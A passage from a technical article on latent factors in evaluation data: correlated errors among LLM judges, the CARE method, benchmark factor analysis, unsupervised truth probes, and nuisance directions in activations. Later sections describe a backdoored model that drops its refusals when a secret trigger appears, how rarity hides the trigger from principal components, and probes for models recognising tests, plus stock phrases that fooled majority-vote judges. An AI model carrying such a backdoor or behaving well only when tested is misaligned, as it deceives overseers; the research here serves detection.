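More subgroups require more detailed labels. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) builds on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal, which gives a sufficient condition for three proxies to determine *r* classes. For each proxy, take the largest number *I* such that any *I* of the classes have linearly independent profiles. The three values of *I* must add up to at least 2*r* + 2. With two-valued labels, each *I* is at most 2, so the sum is at most 6. That is enough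 for two classes, but the condition requires 8 for three. Three-valued labels can reach 9.

Even then, the data determine the two classes but not which is easy and which is hard. Labels that are right 80%, 80% and 70% of the time produce the same agreements as labels that are wrong that often, with easy and hard swapped. Jaffe and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most of the labels are better than guessing. An assumption like this doesn't help if the three labels are all related to something other than difficulty. For example, if long prompts, technical terms and business accounts are all associated with programming, the calculation may return the share of programming prompts instead of the share of hard ones.

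## Telling the nuisance factor from the quality being measured

Principal components and factor analysis, like the calculation from three labels, return unnamed factors, so the analyst has to work out what each one is. Identifying them is especially risky when the measurements are grades, because one of the factors may be the quality the evaluator wants to measure.

EIGENSTRAT treats the strongest shared variation as a nuisance and removes it, whereas an evaluator who averages the grades of several judges assumes that this variation is quality and that everything else roughly cancels out. If the judges have similar loadings, the first principal component weights them almost equally, so it is nearly the same as their average. Applying EIGENSTRAT to the grades would then remove what the evaluator reports as quality.

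The size of a component cannot show which method is right. If eight judges' grades rise and fall together, the judges might all recognise good answers, or they might all like long ones. Either cause can produce the same covariance matrix, so someone who sees only the grades cannot tell them apart.

### AI judges share their mistakes

Many evaluators now use language models as judges, and often combine several in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli counted a decision as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. On 1,000 items, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

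effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

For nine judges, that gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of these items may be ambiguous. But about half of the judges' answers on them were "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of items overall, so the judges also seem to share a bias. Kohli tried two established ways of combining votes, neither of which models a shared cause of error. These methods made up at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access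 to the correct answers.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two answers. Each was right on about 92% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three count as only 1.4 independent judges.

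Hossain and colleagues also distinguish errors that most judges share from errors concentrated in a smaller group. This matters for naming factors because all competent judges should respond to quality. An error confined to three judges out of ten therefore looks different from quality, while one that nearly every judge makes looks just like it.

### How CARE splits the scores

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, ICML 2026) tries to model the shared causes directly. It assumes each judge's score depends on a hidden quality factor and on one or more hidden nuisance factors, such as a preference for length. A few pairs of judges may also be directly linked, perhaps because they are versions of the same model.

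CARE starts from the *precision matrix*, the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, a zero in this matrix means that two judges are unrelated once we know all the other scores. If we could include the hidden factors among those scores, most pairs of judges would have a zero, and only the directly linked pairs would not. Because the factors are missing, the matrix has a second part:

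precision matrix = S − L

**S** contains the direct links and is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. **L** has low rank, meaning it is the sum of a few patterns, one per hidden factor. For example, suppose three judges each have a loading of 1 on a single hidden factor and noise with variance 1. Their covariance matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Its inverse has 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 everywhere else, which is the identity matrix (**S**) minus a matrix with 0.25 in every cell (**L**).

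With real scores, CARE looks for the S and L that minimise

½ × squared error of the fit + γ × (sum of the absolute entries of S + τ × sum of the singular values of L)

The first term in the brackets pushes entries of S towards zero, and the second keeps the rank of L low. The settings γ and τ control the strength of these effects. The next step depends on the type of score.

**CARE-SVD** is for continuous scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10. It treats each eigenvector of L as one hidden factor and takes the one with the largest eigenvalue as quality. Each judge's weight in that eigenvector determines how much that judge contributes to the final score. Zhao and colleagues prove that this recovers the factors (up to sign and order) if the factors are independent, differ in strength and have orthogonal loadings. Small departures from orthogonality cause small errors. But orthogonality is a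 demanding condition. It fails if every judge rewards both quality and length, because two lists of positive loadings cannot be orthogonal.

**CARE-Tensor** is for cases where quality has two values, such as good and bad, and so does the nuisance factor. Every answer then belongs to one of four types, for example good and long. The method works as follows:

1. Use S to divide the judges into three groups with no direct links between them.
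2. For every choice of one judge from each group, multiply the three scores for each answer and average the products over all answers. The results form a three-dimensional table, or tensor.
3. Find the share of each type of answer, and each judge's mean score on it, that reproduce this table.
4. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is good.

The third step works because the groups are independent within each type, so the average product is the product of the averages. Three independent views can determine the solution uniquely, as the three labels did for the share of easy prompts, whereas pairwise correlations do not determine the rotation of the factors. The four types are still unlabelled, so by default CARE-Tensor ranks them by their mean scores along the leading eigenvector of L and labels the top two good. It therefore relies on the same assumption about quality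 as CARE-SVD.

### Results on 12 benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small judges, of up to 14 billion parameters. On six data sets with numerical ratings, they measured the average absolute difference between the combined score and the reference rating, which came from people in most cases. The rivals were majority vote, the plain average, and two methods that estimate how reliable each judge is but ignore shared nuisance factors:

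| Data set | Majority vote | Best rival | CARE-SVD | Reduction from best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 31.15 | 29.07 | 27.63 | 5.0% |
| FeedbackQA (answers) | 0.822 | 0.793 | 0.730 | 7.9% |
| Review-5K (research papers) | 2.608 | 2.274 | 1.957 | 13.9% |
| Summarize (summaries) | 1.417 | 1.362 | 1.325 | 2.7% |
| UltraFeedback (chat answers) | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.623 | 8.4% |
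| Yelp (star ratings) | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.694 | 24.8% |

CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six data sets. The paper's headline error reduction of up to 26.8% is relative to majority vote on UltraFeedback, where majority vote had the highest error of all the methods. The paper also reports average reductions of 12.75% relative to majority vote and 17.37% relative to the plain average. These averages are calculated from summed raw errors, so they depend almost entirely on ASSET, which uses a scale from 0 to 100. Weighting each data set equally gives average reductions of about 17.6% and 15.2%, respectively.

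The other six data sets have two possible answers, such as which of two responses people preferred. The rivals here included three more methods that model individual judges' errors. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Data set | Majority vote | Best rival | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
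| PKU-BETTER | 70.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP (Reddit-style preferences) | 62.6 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the best competing method on every data set except PKU-SAFER, sometimes by a wide margin. CARE-SVD was much less reliable. It did worse than a simple majority vote on three of the six data sets, and on SHP it was only slightly better than chance.

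CARE-Tensor was also harder to fool than the majority vote with wrong answers built around a stock phrase. With the phrase "Thought process:", the majority vote accepted 67.4% of the wrong answers and CARE-Tensor accepted none. With "Step by step", the majority vote accepted 57.1% and CARE-Tensor still accepted 39.2%.

CARE's model does not use correct answers, but Zhao and colleagues used them to choose the settings γ and τ, picking the values that performed best on 15% of each data set, which they had set aside. A company with no labelled answers would have to choose the settings some other way and might get worse results.

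### When the strongest factor is the nuisance

The argument for choosing the leading eigenvector is that all competent judges respond to quality, whereas a nuisance factor is weaker or affects only some of them. Zhao and colleagues illustrated this on FeedbackQA by adding two simple programs that scored answers by features such as length to the judges. CARE-SVD put the length program almost entirely on a second factor, with a loading of 0.74, against 0.10 on the quality factor. Two human judges and most of the language models had loadings near zero on the second factor. The method therefore worked well here, but a factor that affects one program and one small model is easy to recognise.

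They also tried treating each of the other factors as quality. On all six data sets with numerical ratings, the leading factor gave the lowest error. On two of them it was the only factor that CARE-SVD found, so there was more than one factor to choose from on only four. The paper does not report the same check for the preference data sets, where CARE-SVD did worst.

The rule fails if the nuisance factor is stronger than quality. In one simulation, Zhao and colleagues created 36 measurements, of which 24 depended only on the nuisance factor, nine only on quality, and three on both. As they increased the strength of the nuisance factor, the accuracy of CARE-SVD and the simpler methods fell towards 50%, which is chance. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but it had help that it would not normally have. The researchers gave it the correct division into three groups and used a small labelled sample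 to decide which types of answer were good.

A worked example shows how the failure happens. Suppose the company with the two logs sends its answers to eight AI judges. All eight reward length, with a loading of 2. Four of them also reward correctness, with a loading of 1, and the other four ignore it. Length and correctness are unrelated and each has variance 1, and each judge adds independent noise, also with variance 1. Even if CARE-SVD separates S from L perfectly, these are the factors it finds:

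| | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each judge that rewards correctness | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Weight of each judge that ignores correctness | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Correlation of the weighted score with correctness | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of the weighted score with length | 0.95 | −0.21 |

The rule chooses the first factor, which mostly measures length. Making an answer one standard deviation longer raises this score as much as making it 3.8 standard deviations more correct. The plain average of the judges is about equally bad, and its correlation with correctness is 0.24. The second factor is much better because it subtracts the scores of judges that respond only to length from the scores of judges that respond to both length and correctness. Its correlation with correctness is 0.78, and the highest that any weighting of these eight judges could reach is 0.82.

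CARE-Tensor would make the same mistake with its default rule. If length and correctness each had two values, there would be four types of answer, and the two with the highest scores along the first factor would be the long correct answers and the long wrong ones. The method would separate the four types correctly but then label every long answer as good.

Zhao and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to get human ratings for a small set of answers, called anchors, and choose the factor that agrees with them best. With 50 accurate ratings, the company would almost certainly choose the second factor, because a correlation of 0.78 is easy to tell from one of 0.25. The anchors would also determine its sign, which the decomposition leaves undetermined. For CARE-Tensor, anchors can show which types of answer are good.

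The other remedy, which needs no human ratings, is to choose a factor on which many judges have similar loadings over one that a few judges dominate. In this example, it would confirm the wrong choice, because the length factor has nearly equal weights and the correctness factor has weights of opposite signs. This remedy can help when a nuisance affects only a few judges, but not when it affects them all.

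(The paper also offers a formula for overlapping loadings, which subtracts the weights of the other factors from those of the chosen one. In simulations, it improved the estimates when the loadings overlapped and made them slightly worse when they did not.)

Anchors seem to be the best of these options, but they have limits. If the human raters also prefer long answers, their ratings will be biased towards the length factor. And if all eight judges had the same loadings, 1 for correctness and 2 for length, their scores would contain only one shared factor. The anchors would show that this factor was a poor measure of correctness, but there would be no second factor to choose instead.

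Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted set, but use it to choose a voting rule. None of the fixed rules they tested was best both for errors that most judges share and for errors concentrated in a small group. On eight new data sets about factual accuracy, with 100 human-labelled examples from each, their selection method chose a plain majority vote every time. Modelling shared errors is therefore not always worthwhile, and 100 labels can be enough to tell whether it is.

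### General capability, or something else?

The same naming problem arises in tables where each row is an AI model and each column is a benchmark. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies principal component analysis to such a table. The first component explains about half of the variance. It gives all the benchmarks fairly similar positive weights, so the post calls it "General Capability".

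In a parallel analysis, the second component was barely larger than the corresponding component of random data. Its largest positive weights were on tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks in software, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSUniverse (0.37). Tests of video understanding (−0.35) and very difficult mathematics (−0.26) had negative weights. The author first described the component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at mathematics too. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

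Both descriptions, one based on the benchmarks and the other on the models, fit the same numbers, and neither explains what caused the pattern. The author thinks Anthropic probably made its models this way on purpose, which is plausible. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found some support for this explanation by a different method. They gave each model a single capability number and used it to predict the model's benchmark scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. But Ho and colleagues also used Epoch AI's collection of scores, so this is not independent confirmation.

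Epoch AI gives two possible readings of the first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claudiness might also be noise. The analysis filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the shared pattern look stronger than it is.

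Several analyses from 2026 retain only one factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) looks for an equivalent of *g*, the general factor in human intelligence tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, both analysed scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmark tests:

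| Analysis | Rows | Benchmarks | Rule for retaining factors | Variance in the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models | 5 | Kaiser's rule | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | Parallel analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations | 12 | Parallel analysis | 79% |

These results agree that one dimension describes most of the differences between models, but they do not show what that dimension is. Kearns found a dominant factor that looked like a proxy for model size, and describes an earlier study in which Ilić and Gignac found a factor that affected every benchmark and called it "Artificial General Ability". The choice of benchmarks can also matter. The five in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* did not include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scores on MMLU-Pro had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on the coding test HumanEval,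 though this figure may be based on very few models.

Zhu also tested whether the dominant factor could be a model's release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the factor's scores. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark and fitted three factors, the first factor's share of the variance shared across benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall runs from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Removing the effect of release date also removes real progress, because newer models are better partly for reasons that an evaluator wants to measure.

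Factors that are not retained may still be useful for prediction. Zhu's second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required. Yet when Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and used linear methods to predict its scores from the rest, three factors did better than a single average. On four benchmarks of paid professional or agent-style work, the three factors explained 80.8% of the variance in the hidden scores, against 77.1% for the average. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the average did better than the three factors.

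Whether a model's release date is a nuisance factor depends on the comparison. Someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving should not correct for it. A company choosing between two current models could compare only models released at about the same time, so that general progress doesn't determine the ranking.

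## Nuisance directions in a model's internal activations

A table of activations has one row per prompt and often several thousand columns, one for each number in the vector that the network computes, compared with a few dozen columns in a table of benchmark scores. Researchers search these tables for properties of the model, such as whether it represents a statement as true. If they have labelled examples, they can train a simple, usually linear predictor, called a *probe*, to estimate the property from the activations. Otherwise, they have to rely on the strongest pattern in the table, which often comes from how the prompts were written.

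A *direction* in activation space is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation vector. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for the prompt. The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the mean activation vector of one group of prompts from that of another. If one group consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of free-form questions, the result is a direction for format. Groups that differ in topic or wording give directions for those factors.

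If format is correlated with the property of interest in the training examples, a labelled probe can learn the format direction instead. An unlabelled method can return the format direction even without that correlation, because the activations vary more with format than with anything else.

### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, as a way to find out what a language model knows without telling the probe any correct answers. It works as follows:

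1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for both versions. Normalise all the "Yes" versions together and all the "No" versions together, so that the last word alone does not separate them.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), by minimising this loss over all questions:

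[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the consistency and confidence conditions of contrast-consistent search (CCS). For example, suppose a probe outputs *p*(yes) = 1 and *p*(no) = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all other questions. Its loss on a question about cats is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0, and its loss on a question about bridges is also 0. This is the lowest possible loss, so a perfect truth probe cannot do better.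 They also proved that one can turn any CCS probe into a probe for an arbitrary property without changing its loss, after a small correction that makes the loss symmetric.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but they might not be linear, and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using positive and negative film reviews. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half, then trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points. The probes' accuracy on sentiment was 50%, the level of chance. Many of them instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. K-means and the first principal component, both applied to the difference between the two versions of each prompt, also found the random words instead of the sentiment.

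A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative, all three methods mostly predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. The effect was weaker in a version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when the researchers repeated Alice's opinion several times.

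In a subtler test, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion of the text in question, but its examples showed her answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on company texts, while k-means and principal components still mostly found the right one. With an older T5 model, the CCS probe seems to have learned little more than whether a text was about a company.

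A later analysis by Emmons found that the first principal component of the differences was about 97% to 98% as accurate as CCS in the original CCS experiments. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed with each other more than independent methods of the same accuracy would. The consistency condition therefore seems to have little effect, and CCS mostly finds whatever varies most between the two versions of a prompt. The activations still contained information about sentiment, since a probe trained with labels could recover it.

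### Normalising within clusters

"Banana" can interfere with a method that compares two versions of the same prompt, even though both versions end with it. Subtracting one version's activations from the other's should cancel the word itself, but *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the model also represents combinations of features, such as the label "positive" followed by "Banana", and that these do not cancel.

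For example, suppose that changing the label from "negative" to "positive" moves one number in the activations by 4 if the prompt ends in the random word "Banana", but by 2 if it ends in "Shed". CCS normalises over all prompts, which subtracts the average of 3 and leaves +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose a second number moves by +0.6 if "positive" is the true label and by −0.6 if it is not. The first number then has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0.36, so the first principal component separates the prompts by their random word.

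Laurito and colleagues remove the distraction by normalising within clusters:

1. Average the activations of the two versions of each prompt.
2. Cluster these averages. The algorithm they use, HDBSCAN, chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, normalise the "positive" versions together and the "negative" versions together.
4. Train CCS, or compute the first principal component, on the differences as before.

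In the example, the method would subtract 4 in the "Banana" cluster and 2 in the "Shed" cluster, which reduces both distractions to 0 and leaves the ±0.6. The first step keeps the method from removing the truth as well. Every pair contains one true version and one false one, whatever the right answer is, so the average should carry no information about which version is true.

On film reviews with the model Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues report these accuracies:

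| Distraction and method | Ordinary normalisation | Within clusters | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words, first component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion, first component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The results for random words are convincing. Those for Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. The CCS probes on Mistral-7B had an average accuracy close to chance, but only a few of them predicted her opinion. Something else must have caused most of them to fail, so the rise in accuracy to 0.77 is not clear evidence that the clusters removed the effect of her opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions were generally weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they could not reproduce the experiment with company texts on three models.

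Clustering can only remove a nuisance factor that varies within the data. Another test used the same true-or-false questions with three different sets of instructions. The first principal component had an accuracy of 0.66 with the default instructions and 0.79 with either of the others. Normalising within clusters left all three figures unchanged, because every prompt in a given data set had the same instructions.

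### Using pairs to find the nuisance

A researcher who writes the prompts can vary the nuisance factor while keeping everything else the same. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this with the instruction that tells a model how to answer.

Researchers gave each model a question and a proposed answer, and asked, "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." They then built a linear probe, which they call a readout, by subtracting the mean final-layer activation for incorrect answers from the mean for correct ones. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect readout scores 1, and chance is 0.5. The readout scored 0.815 with the original question but 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer *incorrect*?",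 although the proposed answers were the same.

For example, suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is +1 if the proposed answer is correct and −1 if it is not. The second is +1 if the model is about to say "Yes" and −1 if it is about to say "No". With the original question, the two numbers are always equal, so a readout fitted to that question gives them equal weight. With the negated question, they always have opposite signs. A correct answer gives (1, −1) and an incorrect one gives (−1, 1), so both score 0 and the readout cannot tell them apart.

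For each proposed answer, we can subtract the activations for the negated question from those for the original question. A correct answer gives (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), and an incorrect one gives (−1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (0, −2). The first number always cancels, so the differences vary only in the second number. This lets us identify the second number as the nuisance without knowing which answers are correct. Removing it from the readout leaves only the first number, which works for both questions.

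The full procedure does the same with thousands of numbers:

1. **Pair.** Present each input with five forms of response: Yes/No, True/False, A/B, B/A and a full sentence. Subtract the activations for each form from those for each other form. Add the differences between original and negated questions from two other tasks, which are to judge whether one statement follows from another (entailment) and whether a response is safe.
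2. **Decompose.** Centre each set of differences, stack the sets into one table, and apply a singular value decomposition. The leading right singular vectors are the directions in which activations change most when only the instruction changes.
3. **Choose the rank.** Split the inputs into two halves and estimate the directions from each. Keep the largest number of directions for which the two halves give nearly the same subspace (every principal angle between them must have a cosine of at least 0.95). The median was eight.
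4. **Project.** Put these directions into the columns of a matrix **E**, and replace the readout **w** with (**I** − **EE**ᵀ)**w**, which has no component along any of them.

The third step serves a similar purpose to parallel analysis, but it keeps directions that recur in new data rather than directions with more variance than noise.

Jang and colleagues tested the result on instructions that they had left out of the estimation. The figures for correctness are averages over 14 combinations of model and data set, and those for the other two tasks are averages over four models:

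| Task and instruction | Model's own answer | Original readout | After removal | Readout trained on this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correctness, "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
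| Entailment, negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

Removing the nuisance directions recovers nearly everything that a readout trained on the new instruction could find. Some failures were much larger than average. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, the original readout scored 0.174 with the negated question, meaning it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. Removing the directions raised its score to 0.829. The researchers also recorded predictions for another model, Gemma-2-9B, before testing it. Its score with the negated question rose from 0.545 to 0.798 after removal.

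Some instructions in the table were less new to the method than others, however. The pairs used to find the directions included negated questions about entailment and safety, though none about correctness. When Jang and colleagues found the directions using only the five forms of response, the score with the negated question reached just 0.733. With only the negated questions from other tasks, it reached 0.801. The pairs therefore need to include roughly the right kind of change, but not the exact one, since the same negated questions also raised the score for "No means correct" from 0.640 to 0.777.

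Ordinary principal components did not work as a substitute for the paired directions. Removing the same number of leading components lowered the readout's score on the negated question by a median of 0.087, whereas removing the paired directions raised it by 0.093. The results differed because the leading components contained 98.8% of the readout's squared length, compared with about half for the paired directions. Removing the components therefore removed almost everything the readout measured. Applying EIGENSTRAT to the judges' grades would remove the signal of interest in the same way.

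Removing the directions that best identify which instruction the prompt contained did not help either. The two-number example suggests why. If half of the answers are correct, the mean activation is (0, 0) for both questions, so comparing the means would not reveal the second number.

The model might reach a different judgment when the instruction changes. The judgment would then no longer cancel within a pair, and the method could remove part of it. Jang and colleagues repeated the estimation using only pairs in which the model expressed the same judgment both times. The median score with the negated question was 0.784, compared with 0.805 using all pairs, so changed judgments do not seem to explain the result.

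The method finds the nuisance directions without labels, but the readout still needs labelled answers. With labels for both the A/B and B/A forms, averaging over the two forms gave 0.794 on the negated question, nearly as good as the method's 0.802. Reading the activations halfway through the network gave 0.783 with no correction, because the instruction disrupts the readout mainly in later layers. These simpler options may well be enough for someone who only wants a robust readout.

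A related method replaces instructions with paraphrases. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, start from a sentence such as "What is the official language of France?" and create some variants that keep its meaning and others that change it. They then look for directions with a high ratio:

variance when the meaning changes / variance when only the wording changes

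Suppose these variances are 9 and 6 along one direction, and 3 and 0.1 along another. Principal component analysis would rank the first direction higher because it varies more, but its ratio is only 1.5, against 30 for the second. Dasgupta and colleagues used the high-ratio directions to recognise which of several models a set of activations came from. They were right 95.5% of the time, compared with 86.1% using principal components. This is only indirect evidence that the directions capture meaning. The part of the activations left after removing them contained more than wording, since swapping it between two paraphrases still changed the model's output noticeably.

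### No pairs in a log

Pairing requires no labels, but it does require control over the prompts, which nobody had when logs A and B were recorded. Each prompt in the logs occurs once, in one wording, so subtracting the activations for one customer's prompt from those for another's leaves a mixture of differences in topic, wording and difficulty. If the activations come from two different models, the subtraction is meaningless, because a given position in model A's vectors has no particular relation to the same position in model B's.

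If the company still has the prompts and can run the models, it can create pairs by sending each logged prompt again in several formats. This would reveal the directions for format but not for difficulty, because difficulty would be the same in both halves of each pair and would cancel out. Finding a direction for difficulty would require an easy and a hard version of the same prompt. But making "What is 7 + 5?" harder means asking a different question, so the length and content would probably change along with the difficulty.

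A company that has kept only the activations cannot create pairs, so it has to use principal components or clustering. These methods work only if the feature it is looking for is common enough.

### A trigger phrase in 313 prompts, or in 10

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show that the leading principal components can miss a factor when it is rare. They studied a language model with a *backdoor*, which refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger phrase. Their data consisted of 313 harmful prompts, a harmless prompt with similar syntax for each one, and copies of the harmful prompts with the trigger phrase added. The first two principal components separated the prompts with the trigger from those without it when the data included all 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10.

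The model and the phrase were the same in both cases, but the share *s* of triggered prompts fell from a third to about 1.6%. The variance that a subgroup adds to the data is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which fell from 0.222 to 0.015, so the trigger's contribution was about 14 times smaller. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts still contributed about as much as before. Stronger features can push a rare feature out of the leading components even when it is well above the detection limit that noise sets for small subgroups. The trigger might still have been visible in a later component, but an analyst who did not know about it would have had little reason to look there.

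Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a set of tests in which principal components had an F1 score of 0.695 at detecting concepts when half of the examples contained the concept, but 0.038 when 1% did. (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are correct with the share of true cases found.) Most of this drop comes from how F1 works. A detector that catches 70% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data and about 0.04 when 1% of the examples are positive. The experiment with the trigger phrase is better evidence that rarity matters, because the components themselves changed.

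Zhong and Raghunathan avoid the problem by decomposing the *weights*. They subtract the model's weights before further training from its weights afterwards, and use the leading singular vectors of the difference as directions to monitor. On a range of models with backdoors, this flagged 93% to 100% of the outputs that involved a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. The method works however rare the trigger is in the data, but the analyst needs both sets of weights.

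### Do evaluation-awareness probes detect a test, or its format?

Models that behave well only during tests would make safety evaluations misleading. Researchers have therefore tried to use a model's activations to detect *evaluation awareness*, the model's recognition that someone is testing it. They usually train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The labels for this training are confounded with format, because benchmark questions also tend to have a distinctive format, such as four lettered options.

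Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two factors in Llama-3.1-8B. One probe saw only the usual contrast, between benchmark questions and casual user requests of similar length. Another saw both kinds of material in both formats. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test material | Casual user requests | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
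|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Both formats | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe clearly responded to format. Rewriting the user requests in a formal academic style, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect on it, and it missed all of the casual test material. Test recognition by the model could explain why the probe responded to user requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions, since these do look like test questions, but it doesn't explain why the probe missed the casual tests.

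Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between testing and ordinary use, but the evidence for this is weaker. The casual test material came from a data set of everyday dialogues, which a model has little reason to recognise as a test, and another language model wrote all of the rewritten requests. Each of the four groups therefore had its own source, and the probe may have learned to recognise the sources instead. Testing it on prompts from unseen sources would help to settle this.

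Even when the format is controlled, the wording can determine the result. For *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use. Pairing them gave 36 directions for each model, all based on the same tasks. Two directions built with the same wording from different halves of the tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built with different wordings had an average similarity of only 0.37.

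Researchers have used such probes to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested, but two published studies found opposite trends. Noël measured how well each direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones in four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Depending on the wording, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, which includes the results of both published studies. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 wordings and negative for 15.

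Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the models. This figure would probably be higher for a more varied set of models, since these four models' scores, averaged over all wordings, differed by just 0.023. Much of the remaining variance came from different wordings ranking the models differently, so more test items would hardly help. Noël estimates the reliability of a comparison based on one wording at 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

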